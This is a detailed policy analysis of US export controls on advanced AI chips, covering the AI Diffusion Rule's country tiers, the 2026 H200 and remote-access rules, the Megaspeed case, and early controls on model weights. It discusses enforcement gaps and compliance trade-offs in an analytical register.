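**The favoured group** had 18 members besides the United States. Ten were in the EU: France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The others were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose them because their governments had measures to prevent diversion and because their companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass them to outsiders, or rent outsiders enough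 computing power to train a frontier model.

**The barred group** was Macau and the countries in D:5, such as China, Russia and Iran. BIS kept its existing presumption of denial for them.

**The middle group** contained every other country, including Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, India and 17 of the EU's 27 members. Poland, Greece and Portugal were in this group even though they are treaty allies of the United States.

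A buyer in the middle group could get chips in three ways. Small orders needed only a notice to BIS. Larger ones needed a licence, which BIS would presumptively approve until the country reached its cap and then refuse. A buyer could also become a "validated end user", a data-centre company that BIS had approved in advance after checking its security, ownership and business ties to rival governments.

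BIS set the limits in total processing performance. Dividing a limit by about 15,800, the score of one H200, gives its rough equivalent in H200 chips.

| Limit for the middle group | TPP | Approximate number of H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 in total | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap after government assurances, at most | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
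| Approved company, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Approved company, per country, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| Approved company, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

A Polish company that wanted 70,000 H200s could not have bought them under an ordinary licence, because that was more than Poland's entire allowance for three years. If the company had been approved, it could have installed them from the third quarter of 2025, and none would have counted towards Poland's cap. A second approved company could have done the same. The cap mainly limited companies that could not or would not meet the security conditions.

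Companies from the United States and the favoured countries could seek a universal authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere outside the barred group. Holders could put at most 25 per cent of their AI computing power in the middle group, and at most 7 per cent in any one of its countries. American holders also had to keep at least half in the United States. A cloud company with the equivalent of a million H200s could have put up to 70,000 in Malaysia.

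### The case for the tiers

Unlike earlier controls, which dealt with small numbers of chips reaching dangerous users, the Diffusion Rule dealt with large clusters of chips, because training the most powerful models takes thousands of chips working together for months. BIS argued that it could slow the spread of such models by controlling where companies built the biggest clusters. It set the allowances for approved companies in the middle group about 12 months, or one model generation, behind the cluster size it expected frontier developers to need.

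BIS said it regulated partners as well as rivals partly because Chinese companies had already used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips. Thieves could also steal a model from a data centre in an allied country with good export controls, though the risk was lower there. But BIS accepted that foreign companies would find uses for AI that American ones would miss, and that American developers might need to build abroad. A total ban outside the favoured group would have lost those benefits, so BIS offered more chips in exchange for better security.

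Governments could make the same exchange. A country that gave Washington adequate assurances about protecting chips could have its cap raised by up to 100 per cent. The rule was more generous to partners here than its reputation suggests, because it offered them a measurable reward for becoming trustworthy. Malaysia's later trade agreement offered no such reward.

The rule also depended on the assumptions that buyers with a cap would wait for American chips instead of looking for others, and that allies would accept a public ranking.

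### Objections and the end of enforcement

On the day the White House announced the rule, the European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič objected that its ranking of countries restricted some EU members and not others. They called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk". The distinction was awkward within the EU's single market. A German company could buy freely for a site in Germany, but the German subsidiary of a Polish company could not use the same exception, because BIS also considered where the parent company was headquartered.

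Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, said the rule would weaken American competitiveness. Microsoft was better placed than most to get a universal authorisation, but its president, Brad Smith, asked the Trump administration to drop the quantity limits while keeping the security standards. In February 2025 he argued that customers in the middle group would doubt whether they could get enough American computing power and would turn to Chinese suppliers.

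Smith's objection was stronger on confidence than on quantities. Few companies outside the United States and China were likely to need more than 320,000 H200s in one country by 2027. But they had to plan data centres years ahead, BIS had not set any limits beyond 2027, and approval required what BIS called an "intensive application process". It was less clear that buyers could switch to Chinese hardware in 2025, given Huawei's shortages.

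BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". The administration promised a replacement but did not publish one. The old text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and exporters had to work out which parts still applied.

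### The H200 rule of January 2026

The next major change came in January 2026, when BIS moved to case-by-case review for some chips shipped from the United States. This helped buyers in China, the main target of the controls. BIS set ceilings of 21,000 on TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second on memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can fetch data.

AMD's MI325X falls just under those ceilings, with a performance score of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both, so BIS continued to presume denial of license applications for it.

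To qualify for the easier review, BIS required an exporter to show that:

- **Americans come first.** The sale must not delay any order from a customer in the United States or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- **Volume stays limited.** Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the number shipped for use in the United States.
- **The chips match their description.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test a sample from each shipment there. It must have no financial interest in the sale.
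- **The buyer screens its own customers.** The Chinese recipient must have procedures to stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must list remote users based in, or owned from, China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

The bans on military users remained. BIS expected only about 100 extra licence applications a year, but one application can cover a very large order.

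The 50 per cent limit is looser than it sounds because it applies to each product separately and grows with American sales. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers, it could have sought permission to send 300,000 to China. That is six times Poland's basic allowance under the Diffusion Rule, although approved companies in Poland could have obtained more. AMD's chip would have had a separate limit.

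Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, so sending them to the United States for testing also let Washington charge a 25 per cent import tariff. Trump had said in December 2025 that the US government would take a 25 per cent share of H200 sales to China.

Under the rule, BIS also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China, so a Chinese cloud company had a better chance of getting H200s for Shanghai than for Singapore. This makes some sense if officials care most about routing every sale through American testing, but little sense if they care about who ends up with the computing power, since American officials can inspect a data centre in Singapore much more easily than one in Shanghai.

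### Should the United States sell to China?

BIS justified the change by citing the security benefits of American leadership in AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had earlier given a more specific reason. In July 2025, after the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the weaker H20, he said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

The argument for selling Nvidia's H200 to China is that Chinese developers will buy chips from someone. If they buy from Nvidia, they will keep writing software for CUDA, which makes Huawei's chips harder to adopt later. Huawei would lose revenue and the demanding customers who would help it find and fix faults. Nvidia would earn money for research, and the US government could still cut off supply in a crisis. American companies would still have the best hardware, because the H200 is from an older generation than the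 B200.

Opponents doubt that an H200 would replace a Huawei chip. Chinese developers are so short of computing power that they could buy every H200 on offer and every good chip Huawei can make. The sales would then add to China's total computing power and take little from Huawei. This concern is more serious because the H200's TPP is more than six times that of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls.

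Dependence may also be weaker than Lutnick suggested. A cut-off would stop future deliveries but would not switch off chips already running in China. Beijing can also limit the dependence by making companies buy domestic chips or refusing imports. The customer checks are another weak point, because they rely on a Chinese company to keep out users with links to its own government, and American officials normally need Beijing's cooperation to inspect a site in China.

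Opponents of selling H200s to China have the better argument while China is short of chips, because an extra H200 then adds the most to its AI capacity and displaces the fewest Chinese-made chips. The case for selling would be stronger if Huawei could make enough good chips to meet Chinese demand, but by then there would be less Chinese dependence on American chips to preserve.

### The May 2026 guidance on Chinese parents

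Companies had meanwhile become unsure whether the 2023 ownership test still applied outside China. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule had moved the test into a new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, an exporter could plausibly conclude that the test no longer applied either, and that a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could buy H200s without a licence.

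BIS rejected that reading in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May. The ownership test was older than the Diffusion Rule, so BIS had never stopped enforcing it. Exporters still needed a licence to supply any company headquartered in D:5 or Macau, or whose ultimate parent was there, wherever the chips were going. A law-firm note, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026), described the guidance as resolving an ambiguity that the retreat from the Diffusion Rule had created.

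BIS did not want the clarification to shut down working data centres, so it told genuine operators that were otherwise following the regulations that they could continue to use and service their chips "until further notice". This was a sensible concession to companies that had misread confusing rules, but it also let some Chinese-owned sites keep chips they should have needed a licence to buy.

The guidance covered buying advanced AI chips but not renting them. A Chinese company needed a licence to buy the chips through its Singapore subsidiary, but it could rent them from a Singaporean owner without one. Officials still assumed that the risk came from whoever owned a chip.

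### Five more countries, November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim final rule, which took effect three days later, before the public had commented. The rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre, wherever it is located, that provides large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.

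The Department of Commerce put these five on the list because of the risk of diversion, which it called "higher-than-normal" in one passage and "unacceptable" in another. The two terms imply quite different judgments of a partner, since a higher-than-normal risk may still be worth accepting.

The licence requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The exporter must still report these shipments, and Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the reports are monthly. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian, German or Japanese competitor needs one. Under the Diffusion Rule, German, Japanese and American companies could all have applied for the same universal authorisation.

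The Biden administration trusted companies from countries with good export controls. In the most important change to how Washington treats allies, the November rule gives only American companies automatic access to advanced AI chips in these five countries. Every other operator there must ask permission, even if its home government is a treaty ally.

The rule also affects companies that design chips. Factories and packaging firms must presume that certain advanced chips are AI chips for data centres, and so subject to control, unless they can show otherwise. Designers in countries that need a licence now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption. A start-up in Singapore could therefore have trouble getting its own chip made in Taiwan.

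Morrison Foerster adds that the rule restored the older licence requirements for the countries BIS had listed in 2023. It also formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the country caps. Poland and Switzerland, whose purchases the Diffusion Rule would have capped, can again buy chips without a licence. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change the details.

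### Why these countries, and who decided

The rule's timing had a lot to do with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across Southeast Asia. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that authorities in Singapore and the United States are investigating whether Megaspeed broke their laws.

Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, reports that Singapore's government called the country "a trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to evade other countries' laws. Garekar reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry had repeatedly asked the US Justice Department and the FBI for help with its investigations and received little. A policy aimed at governments that tolerate evasion is a poor fit for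 Singapore, which investigates diversion and asks for American help.

The Department of Commerce says it may respond to such governments with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. It could therefore punish a lapse in chip enforcement by restricting trade in unrelated goods. Okun and Viterale (2026), in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, argue that firms in Singapore and Malaysia will find it harder to work with both American and Chinese technology.

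Both the rule's contents and its authorship were unusual. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." By contrast, BIS had written the Diffusion Rule after about a year of work with the Defense, Energy and State Departments and the intelligence agencies.

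BIS did not explain why it drew attention to the authorship. It may have wanted to distance itself from a policy it had not chosen. BIS must still answer exporters' questions and decide their applications, which is difficult in practice because other officials wrote the text.

### Country, headquarters or security

The table shows how the rules would treat several companies that want to place a large order for H200s, assuming none of them rents significant computing power to Chinese companies.

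| Buyer and location | October 2023 rules | AI Diffusion Rule as written | Rules since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French company in France | No licence | No licence, but must certify | No licence |
| Polish company in Poland | No licence | Authorisation, or licence within the country cap | No licence |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | No licence | Authorisation, or licence within the country cap | Licence |
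| German company in Malaysia | No licence | Authorisation, or licence with presumed approval | Licence |
| American company in Malaysia | No licence | Authorisation, or licence with presumed approval | No licence, but exporter reports |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore | Licence | Licence with presumed denial | Licence |
| Chinese company in China | Licence with presumed denial | Licence with presumed denial | Licence with case-by-case review, if shipped from the US |

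**Sorting by country** is the easiest method to administer. A customs officer can read the destination on a shipping form, and a government that wants better treatment knows it must improve its own enforcement. But the method treats a careful bank and a smuggler's front company alike if they are in the same country. A front company that finds Malaysia too difficult can also order from the Philippines, which is not on the list, and the Commerce Secretary can add a country only after someone notices the shift. Partners, including the officials whose help Washington needs, also take being listed as a public insult.

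**Sorting buyers by headquarters** covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies that a country list misses. It fails when the buyer has no Chinese parent but is buying for a company that does. Owners can also hide behind shell companies or set up a new parent company in Singapore. Exporters often can't discover this because they see a customer's company documents but not its private agreements.

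American companies also receive more trust under this method than their nationality alone justifies. Super Micro, an American server supplier and major Nvidia partner, is part of Singapore's investigation into possible false declarations about server purchases, and Garekar reports that it is also under scrutiny in the United States. Nobody has shown that a supplier's conduct predicts how American cloud companies will behave, but a local employee can divert a shipment even if the company is headquartered in California. The better reason for the exclusion is that American prosecutors can reach the parent company's executives and records.

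**Sorting by the data centre's security** matches the actual risk most closely, because inspectors can check who enters the building, who controls the machines and whether the chips are still there. Operators qualify or fail on their own practices, whether they are Malaysian or American. The method is slow and expensive, though. Under the Diffusion Rule, even a company with a universal authorisation had to give BIS 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new site. Large cloud companies can cope with such delays more easily than local start-ups.

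Good locks and cameras also don't show whether a legitimate customer is training a model for a rival's military. An operator's security plan can't bind its government, which might later seize the chips or change sides. BIS seems to have recognised these problems in 2025, when it limited how much computing power even approved companies could place in one country.

The methods work better together, and the Diffusion Rule combined all three. Its approved data centres were probably the part most worth keeping, because the strongest objections concerned the caps and the ranking of allies. In the five countries on the November list, a local company cannot earn the American exclusion by improving its security, because the exclusion depends entirely on where a company is headquartered. Singapore's ministries said they were exploring with Washington how to arrange "trusted access" for Singapore companies,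 which would require a test that those companies can pass.

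## Remote access to chips in foreign data centres

Even a Singapore company that won "trusted access" to advanced chips would face limits on whom it could rent them to. Renting out chips involves both chip policy and data policy. For example, a developer in Shanghai could rent 1,000 of Nvidia's H200s in a data centre in Osaka, send code and training data there over the internet, and receive the finished model the same way. The chips would stay in Japan, which may buy them freely, so customs officers would have no restricted shipment to stop. The US data security rule would apply only if the training data included enough Americans' records.

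Chinese companies have legally gained large-scale access to Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes how INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, which BIS would presumptively refuse to license for sale to China. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

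### Why renting was not an export

BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains the reasoning in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An export happens when a machine, code or controlled technology goes abroad. A foreigner who uses software on an American server, but cannot download it and gets no code or licence key, has received none of these.

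BIS qualified this position in May 2025, warning that supplying chips to a cloud provider could require a licence if the supplier knew that the provider would train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The law firm Baker McKenzie connects that guidance to the catch-all controls in Part 744 of the regulations, which depend on how a buyer will use an item. Those controls still did not cover ordinary commercial training. BIS could also have restricted rentals through conditions on chip export licences, but Tan reports that it had not historically done so.

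Some members of Congress wanted to change the definition itself. An earlier Remote Access Security Act passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. A revised version passed the House by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*). Two Republican and two Democratic senators backed a companion bill. In June the House sponsor, Lawler, tried to attach the text to a larger bill through his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The Senate does not appear to have passed either version.

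The House text of the *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction, over a network, from a different location. It covers negligent as well as deliberate access. The bill would let BIS require licences for remote access and penalise violations. Baker McKenzie says it would cover software services as well as rented infrastructure, and so might include paid access to an AI model.

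The Chip Security Act, another bill listed in American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, would require sellers to build in ways to verify a chip's location. This would not restrict remote rentals, because a chip can be rented out without leaving its permitted location.

The November 2026 rule instead leaves the 2009 doctrine partly in place. A supplier needs a licence to provide chips for certain rentals, but the customer doesn't need a separate licence to log in. This let the administration act without waiting for Congress, but it left a gap. Selling a chip to an American company for use in Virginia isn't an export, so the Shanghai developer can probably still rent it there. The Remote Access Security Act would cover rentals both abroad and in the United States. Tan had warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese firms to rent in the United States instead.

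### How the end-use control works

The new control is section 744.24 of the regulations. A supplier needs a licence if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. **Is it a covered item?** The control applies to AI chips, computers containing them, and related software and technology. It leaves out high-bandwidth memory sold separately.
2. **Does the supplier have "knowledge" of the end use?** In US export law this includes awareness of a high probability, which officials can infer if someone deliberately avoids finding out. The test applies at the time of the export, re-export or transfer.
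3. **Will the data centre serve a restricted customer?** This means any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. Indirect access counts, so renting through a reseller doesn't avoid the rule.
4. **Will it provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to such customers?**
5. **Will they use it for something other than a commercial recommender system?** Online shops and social media companies use these systems to choose which products or posts to show.

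On the third question, the licence requirement depends on whether the customer is headquartered in certain countries, but the Department of Commerce also expects data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate whether anyone in those countries directly or indirectly owns or controls the customer. A Singapore-headquartered start-up with a large Chinese shareholder may therefore be a permitted customer but still take weeks to clear.

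BIS reviews these applications case by case. It described the rule as bringing remote access into line with controls on physical shipments, but shipments still face stricter review. There is a presumption of denial for selling B200s to a Chinese company for use in Shanghai, but not for supplying B200s that the same company would rent in Osaka. Renting therefore remains the more promising legal route to the best chips, at least under the rules as written.

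The control still applies after a chip's first sale. Suppose an Osaka operator buys 1,000 H200s for a Japanese bank, and the bank leaves two years later. Renting the chips to the Shanghai developer would then be a change of use that needs a licence, even if the operator had sold them to a new owner who had no part in the original export.

US export controls usually allow a small share of American parts in a foreign-made product, under what is known as the *de minimis* exemption. According to Morrison Foerster, a company that knows of a prohibited use can't use this exemption for covered American-origin chips, even if they are built into an expensive Japanese supercomputer.

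The rule's treatment of existing services is its least settled part. Data centres that already provided this much computing power to restricted customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Only these operators have the extra time. The rule itself took effect immediately, although Garekar reported that all of it would start after 90 days.

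An operator that continues its old service could lose its next shipment of chips, although the rule does not clearly say that continuing is illegal. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable". An operator that bought its chips lawfully, when BIS did not treat rental as an export, has a good argument that it broke no rule, but that may not help a company that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips.

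### How many chips reach the threshold

The threshold applies to the combined total processing performance (TPP) of the individual chips. The US licence application instructions, as reproduced on the trade regulation website CustomsMobile, use the same method. Nvidia publishes the same 16-bit speed for the full-speed H100 and the H200, so both have a TPP of about 15,800.

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

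These chips fit in 95 standard eight-chip servers. With newer chips, it takes fewer to reach the limit. Nvidia's B200, for example, performs about 2,250 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000.

| Chip | TPP each | Chips needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,800 | about 760 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | about 575 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | about 334 |

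Tencent's 15,000 B200s total 540 million TPP, or 45 times the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would total nearly seven times the threshold if each performed like a B200. Tan judges that INF Tech's cluster could fine-tune a frontier model but was orders of magnitude too small to train a new one. The threshold is therefore far below the size of the clusters that most worry officials.

A cluster of 760 H100s could still train a capable model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, which it released in December 2024. It used H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. The 760 H100s could supply that many hours in about five months. V3 is old by the standards of late 2026, but a limit set at the size of the newest training clusters would not have covered its training.

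TPP measures speed, so the threshold ignores how long a customer uses the chips. A customer with 750 H200s for three years stays below it, while a customer with 800 for a week exceeds it despite getting far less computing in total. A limit based on chip-hours would have reflected training capacity better, but a supplier would have found it harder to predict chip-hours when shipping the chips.

Operators must also add up the chips at "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. For example, a company renting H200s to Chinese customers at sites in Tokyo and Osaka would have to count the chips at both sites together if the sites were linked in this way.

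| H200s rented to Chinese customers | Total TPP | If the sites are separate | If the sites are linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 in Tokyo, 350 in Osaka | 11.1 million | No licence | No licence |
| 500 in Tokyo, 500 in Osaka | 15.8 million | No licence | Licence |
| 800 in Tokyo, none in Osaka | 12.6 million | Licence | Licence |

In the middle row, a network connection determines the result even though it adds no chips. Cloud companies commonly link their sites so they can move work away from a busy or broken one. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to restricted customers, but this would lose some of the efficiency that comes from linking sites.

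It is also unclear which customers' use an operator must add together. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H200s in the same building, neither exceeds the threshold alone, but their combined total does. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as covering a data centre's service to all restricted companies combined, while the Commerce Department's explanation refers to computing power for "an entity". A cautious operator will count all restricted companies' use together until BIS clarifies the rule.

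### The Megaspeed case

The Singapore company Megaspeed supplied computing power to Chinese customers from its Southeast Asian data centres. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia were worth $12 billion. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Macau Daily Times, 2026) says the company is suspected of diverting chips to China.

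EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives the official chronology. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected a site in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

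Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, illustrates the difficulty of controlling remote access to chips. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the company had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted. Diversion is a separate issue from remote access, in which a Chinese company rents computing power from a foreign data centre and the chips never enter China.

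The scandal probably hastened the rule but can't have been its origin. Wang (2026) had already reported in August, in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*, that controls might expand to remote use.

The Megaspeed case is also a weaker argument for section 744.24 than it first appears. The new control addresses renting computing power to Chinese companies, which American law allowed at the time of Megaspeed's alleged conduct. Sending chips to China was already illegal, and investigators have not publicly proved that the company did so. Stopping such shipments depends on inspections, criminal investigations and perhaps the new licence requirement for chips going to Singapore and four other countries.

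### Reactions in Southeast Asia and Washington

Singapore's government avoided criticising the rule directly. Its ministries said they were asking affected companies about the impact and would protect access to advanced chips for "legitimate companies". Garekar writes that the crackdown could "snuff out" the region's data-centre boom and would create two tiers of operator, since American cloud companies don't need the country-based licence. But that exclusion doesn't appear to extend to the end-use control in section 744.24. Microsoft could ship chips to its own site in Singapore without a country-based licence, but would need an end-use licence if it planned to rent 1,000 H200s there to Alibaba.

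Malaysia is at least as exposed, because Megaspeed was building a large data centre at Kota Tinggi in the south of the country. The permit Malaysia introduced in July 2025 covers American chips that leave or pass through the country, so it doesn't apply to chips that stay there for a Chinese customer to use. If Malaysia ratified its trade agreement with the United States, its promise to align with American export controls could extend to renting chips to Chinese customers. The government would then have to help enforce a rule that threatens a major source of demand for the country's data centres.

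Losing Chinese customers may cost Southeast Asia's cloud providers more than meeting the higher compliance demands that Wang had expected. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's planned computing power for five to seven years. Some operators may have borrowed against that income to build data centres. Operators with such customers now have three months to obtain a licence or replace them, or they risk losing future chips.

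John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he says the best American chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", which overstates a policy that allows case-by-case approval. President Trump went further on 20 November, saying that the administration was keeping data centres out of other countries because China would end up with them, and promising "tremendous penalties" for companies that built there. EconoTimes reports that Trump gave no details and had not briefed officials. The rule contains no such ban, and one would conflict with the administration's campaign to export American AI.

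Tan's analysis, written before the rule, gives good reasons for both control and restraint. It makes little sense to block the sale of a chip but ignore its rental. Blocking rentals also gives Washington more to bargain with, because Beijing needs licences to buy chips less when its companies can rent better ones. The case for restraint is that Washington can give up this leverage only once and that Beijing could retaliate, as it did when it answered the 2025 rule on Chinese subsidiaries with sweeping export restrictions on rare earths. This time China's government has called the controls "economic coercion".

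Another argument for restraint is that rentals let American intelligence agencies learn what Chinese developers are doing. Under US surveillance law, the government can compel American cloud providers to hand over information about foreigners abroad. But this applies mainly to American providers, and Tan suspects that Chinese companies prefer third countries because the US government can see less there. If the rule pushed some of them into American data centres, the agencies would learn more, but the rule would do less to limit China's computing power.

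### Does the rule break promises on data flows?

The rule limits the supply of chips to a business that depends on sending data to China, but it doesn't prohibit sending the data, which makes a legal challenge under a data-flow agreement difficult. The 2019 US-Japan digital trade agreement protects data transfers that companies need for their business. The Osaka operator could argue that it needs such transfers to serve its Shanghai customer, but Washington would reply that the operator may exchange any data it likes using other chips. The agreement also lets each government decide what its own security requires, and it provides no dispute panel.

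Screening by headquarters is still discrimination in the ordinary sense. If a company from Seoul and a company from Shanghai request the same chips for the same work, only the Shanghai company needs a licence. China could make a stronger case under the WTO's rules on goods, which generally forbid export restrictions and require equal treatment of members. It filed a complaint against the first chip controls in December 2022.

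The United States would rely on the WTO's security exception, which covers action a member "considers necessary" in certain circumstances, including the supply of a military and emergencies in international relations. In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel ruled that panels may check whether those circumstances exist. The United States rejects that view. It has also blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, so it can appeal an unfavourable ruling and leave the case unresolved. In practice, the exception will probably protect the rule even if a panel rejects the argument.

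Partner governments could have more difficulty restricting remote access. A Singapore operator that turns away a Chinese customer to protect its chip supply is making a business decision, but if Singapore's government ordered all operators to do so, China could object under the RCEP trade agreement, which both countries have joined. Singapore could invoke RCEP's self-judging security exception, but it would have to tell China, its largest trading partner, that Chinese customers threatened Singapore's own security.

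The political damage extends beyond these treaties. American negotiators have long asked other governments not to exclude cloud companies for being American. A European official who wants to keep hospital records away from Amazon can now cite an American rule that also treats the location of a company's headquarters as a measure of risk. The "trusted borders" wording in Malaysia's agreement could accommodate both policies, but only because it lets each government decide whom to trust.

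### What operators can verify, and the cost to privacy

An operator knows how many chips each customer has reserved because it bills for them, so it can apply the threshold without looking at anyone's data. Finding out who the customer is takes more work. According to Tan, a shell company can conceal the real owner, a virtual private network can disguise where users connect from, and a developer can hide a training run by dividing it among several data centres.

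If the Shanghai developer rented 500 H200s in Osaka and another 500 from an unrelated company in Manila, each operator would see a customer well below the threshold. The definition of linked data centres seems to fit one operator's network better than connections a customer makes between operators. Dividing the work would slow training, because data takes longer to travel between cities than within one data centre, but a customer with no legal alternative might accept the delay.

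Under the exemption for recommender systems, the operator has to know what the customer is doing, because chips that choose videos for a social media app can also train a language model. The operator can ask for a signed declaration, which takes little effort but is easy to falsify. It can also monitor power use and network traffic. Large training runs usually keep hundreds of chips busy and exchanging data for weeks, while demand for recommendations rises and falls with the number of people online. These patterns are useful warning signs, but they don't prove what a program does.

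More certainty would require the operator to inspect the customer's code and files. Cloud providers generally say they don't monitor workloads, partly to protect privacy, although Tan notes that they have the technical ability. Inspection could expose trade secrets and medical records to the operator's staff. It could also breach the operator's contracts or European data law. Customers from every country might worry about who else would see what the operator found, since the inspection would be meant to satisfy an American regulator.

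The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) predicts that controls on remote access to American data centres would require "know your customer" checks like those banks use. Tan would apply strict checks to companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, and audit any customer renting more than a set amount of computing power. With this threshold, a hospital renting 16 chips would avoid an audit meant for a developer renting 1,000. Operators would also need to make resellers identify their large customers, because otherwise the checks would cover only the resellers themselves.

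Identity checks will miss some well-hidden owners, especially since American auditors have found BIS already stretched by its work on hardware. Reading customers' files would compromise their privacy and do little to reveal those owners or show whether the operator needs a licence, because a training program looks much the same whether its owner is headquartered in Seoul or Shanghai.

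## Export controls on AI models

A Shanghai developer that can't rent enough chips in Osaka could instead turn to a model that someone else has trained. It might obtain a copy, pay to use the model over the internet, or train an imitation on the model's answers. Rules about who may buy chips do little to prevent this.

### Copies, access and imitation

Copying a model's weights is the most complete way to transfer it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights would take up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Anyone who has the file can run the model in private, remove its safeguards and make more copies. A government therefore has to act before the file leaves, by licensing deliberate transfers and requiring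 developers to guard against theft.

When a customer uses a model over a network, prompts and replies cross the border while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Tech Policy Press describes this as access to a capability rather than possession of the technology. The provider can end that access in minutes, so a government can act late and still be effective, but only if the provider knows who its customers are and keeps checking for as long as the service runs.

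In distillation, a developer uses a stronger model in the ordinary way, but sends it a very large number of questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer never gets the original weights, and the imitation may be weak on anything it didn't ask about. If a company wants ten million answers and spreads the work over 20,000 accounts, each account asks 500 questions, which a busy programmer could ask in a few weeks. An export licence is a poor tool against this. Providers have to compare accounts, notice that thousands of them are asking related questions, and close them before the company has what it needs.

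### The classification for closed weights

For AI models, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled only the transfer of weights. Its new classification, 4E091, covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law firm King & Spalding notes that it excluded smaller closed models and all open-weight models.

Ten thousand H200s, running at 40 per cent of their top speed for dense 16-bit arithmetic, would need most of a year to reach the threshold:

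10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4) ≈ 25 million seconds, or about 290 days

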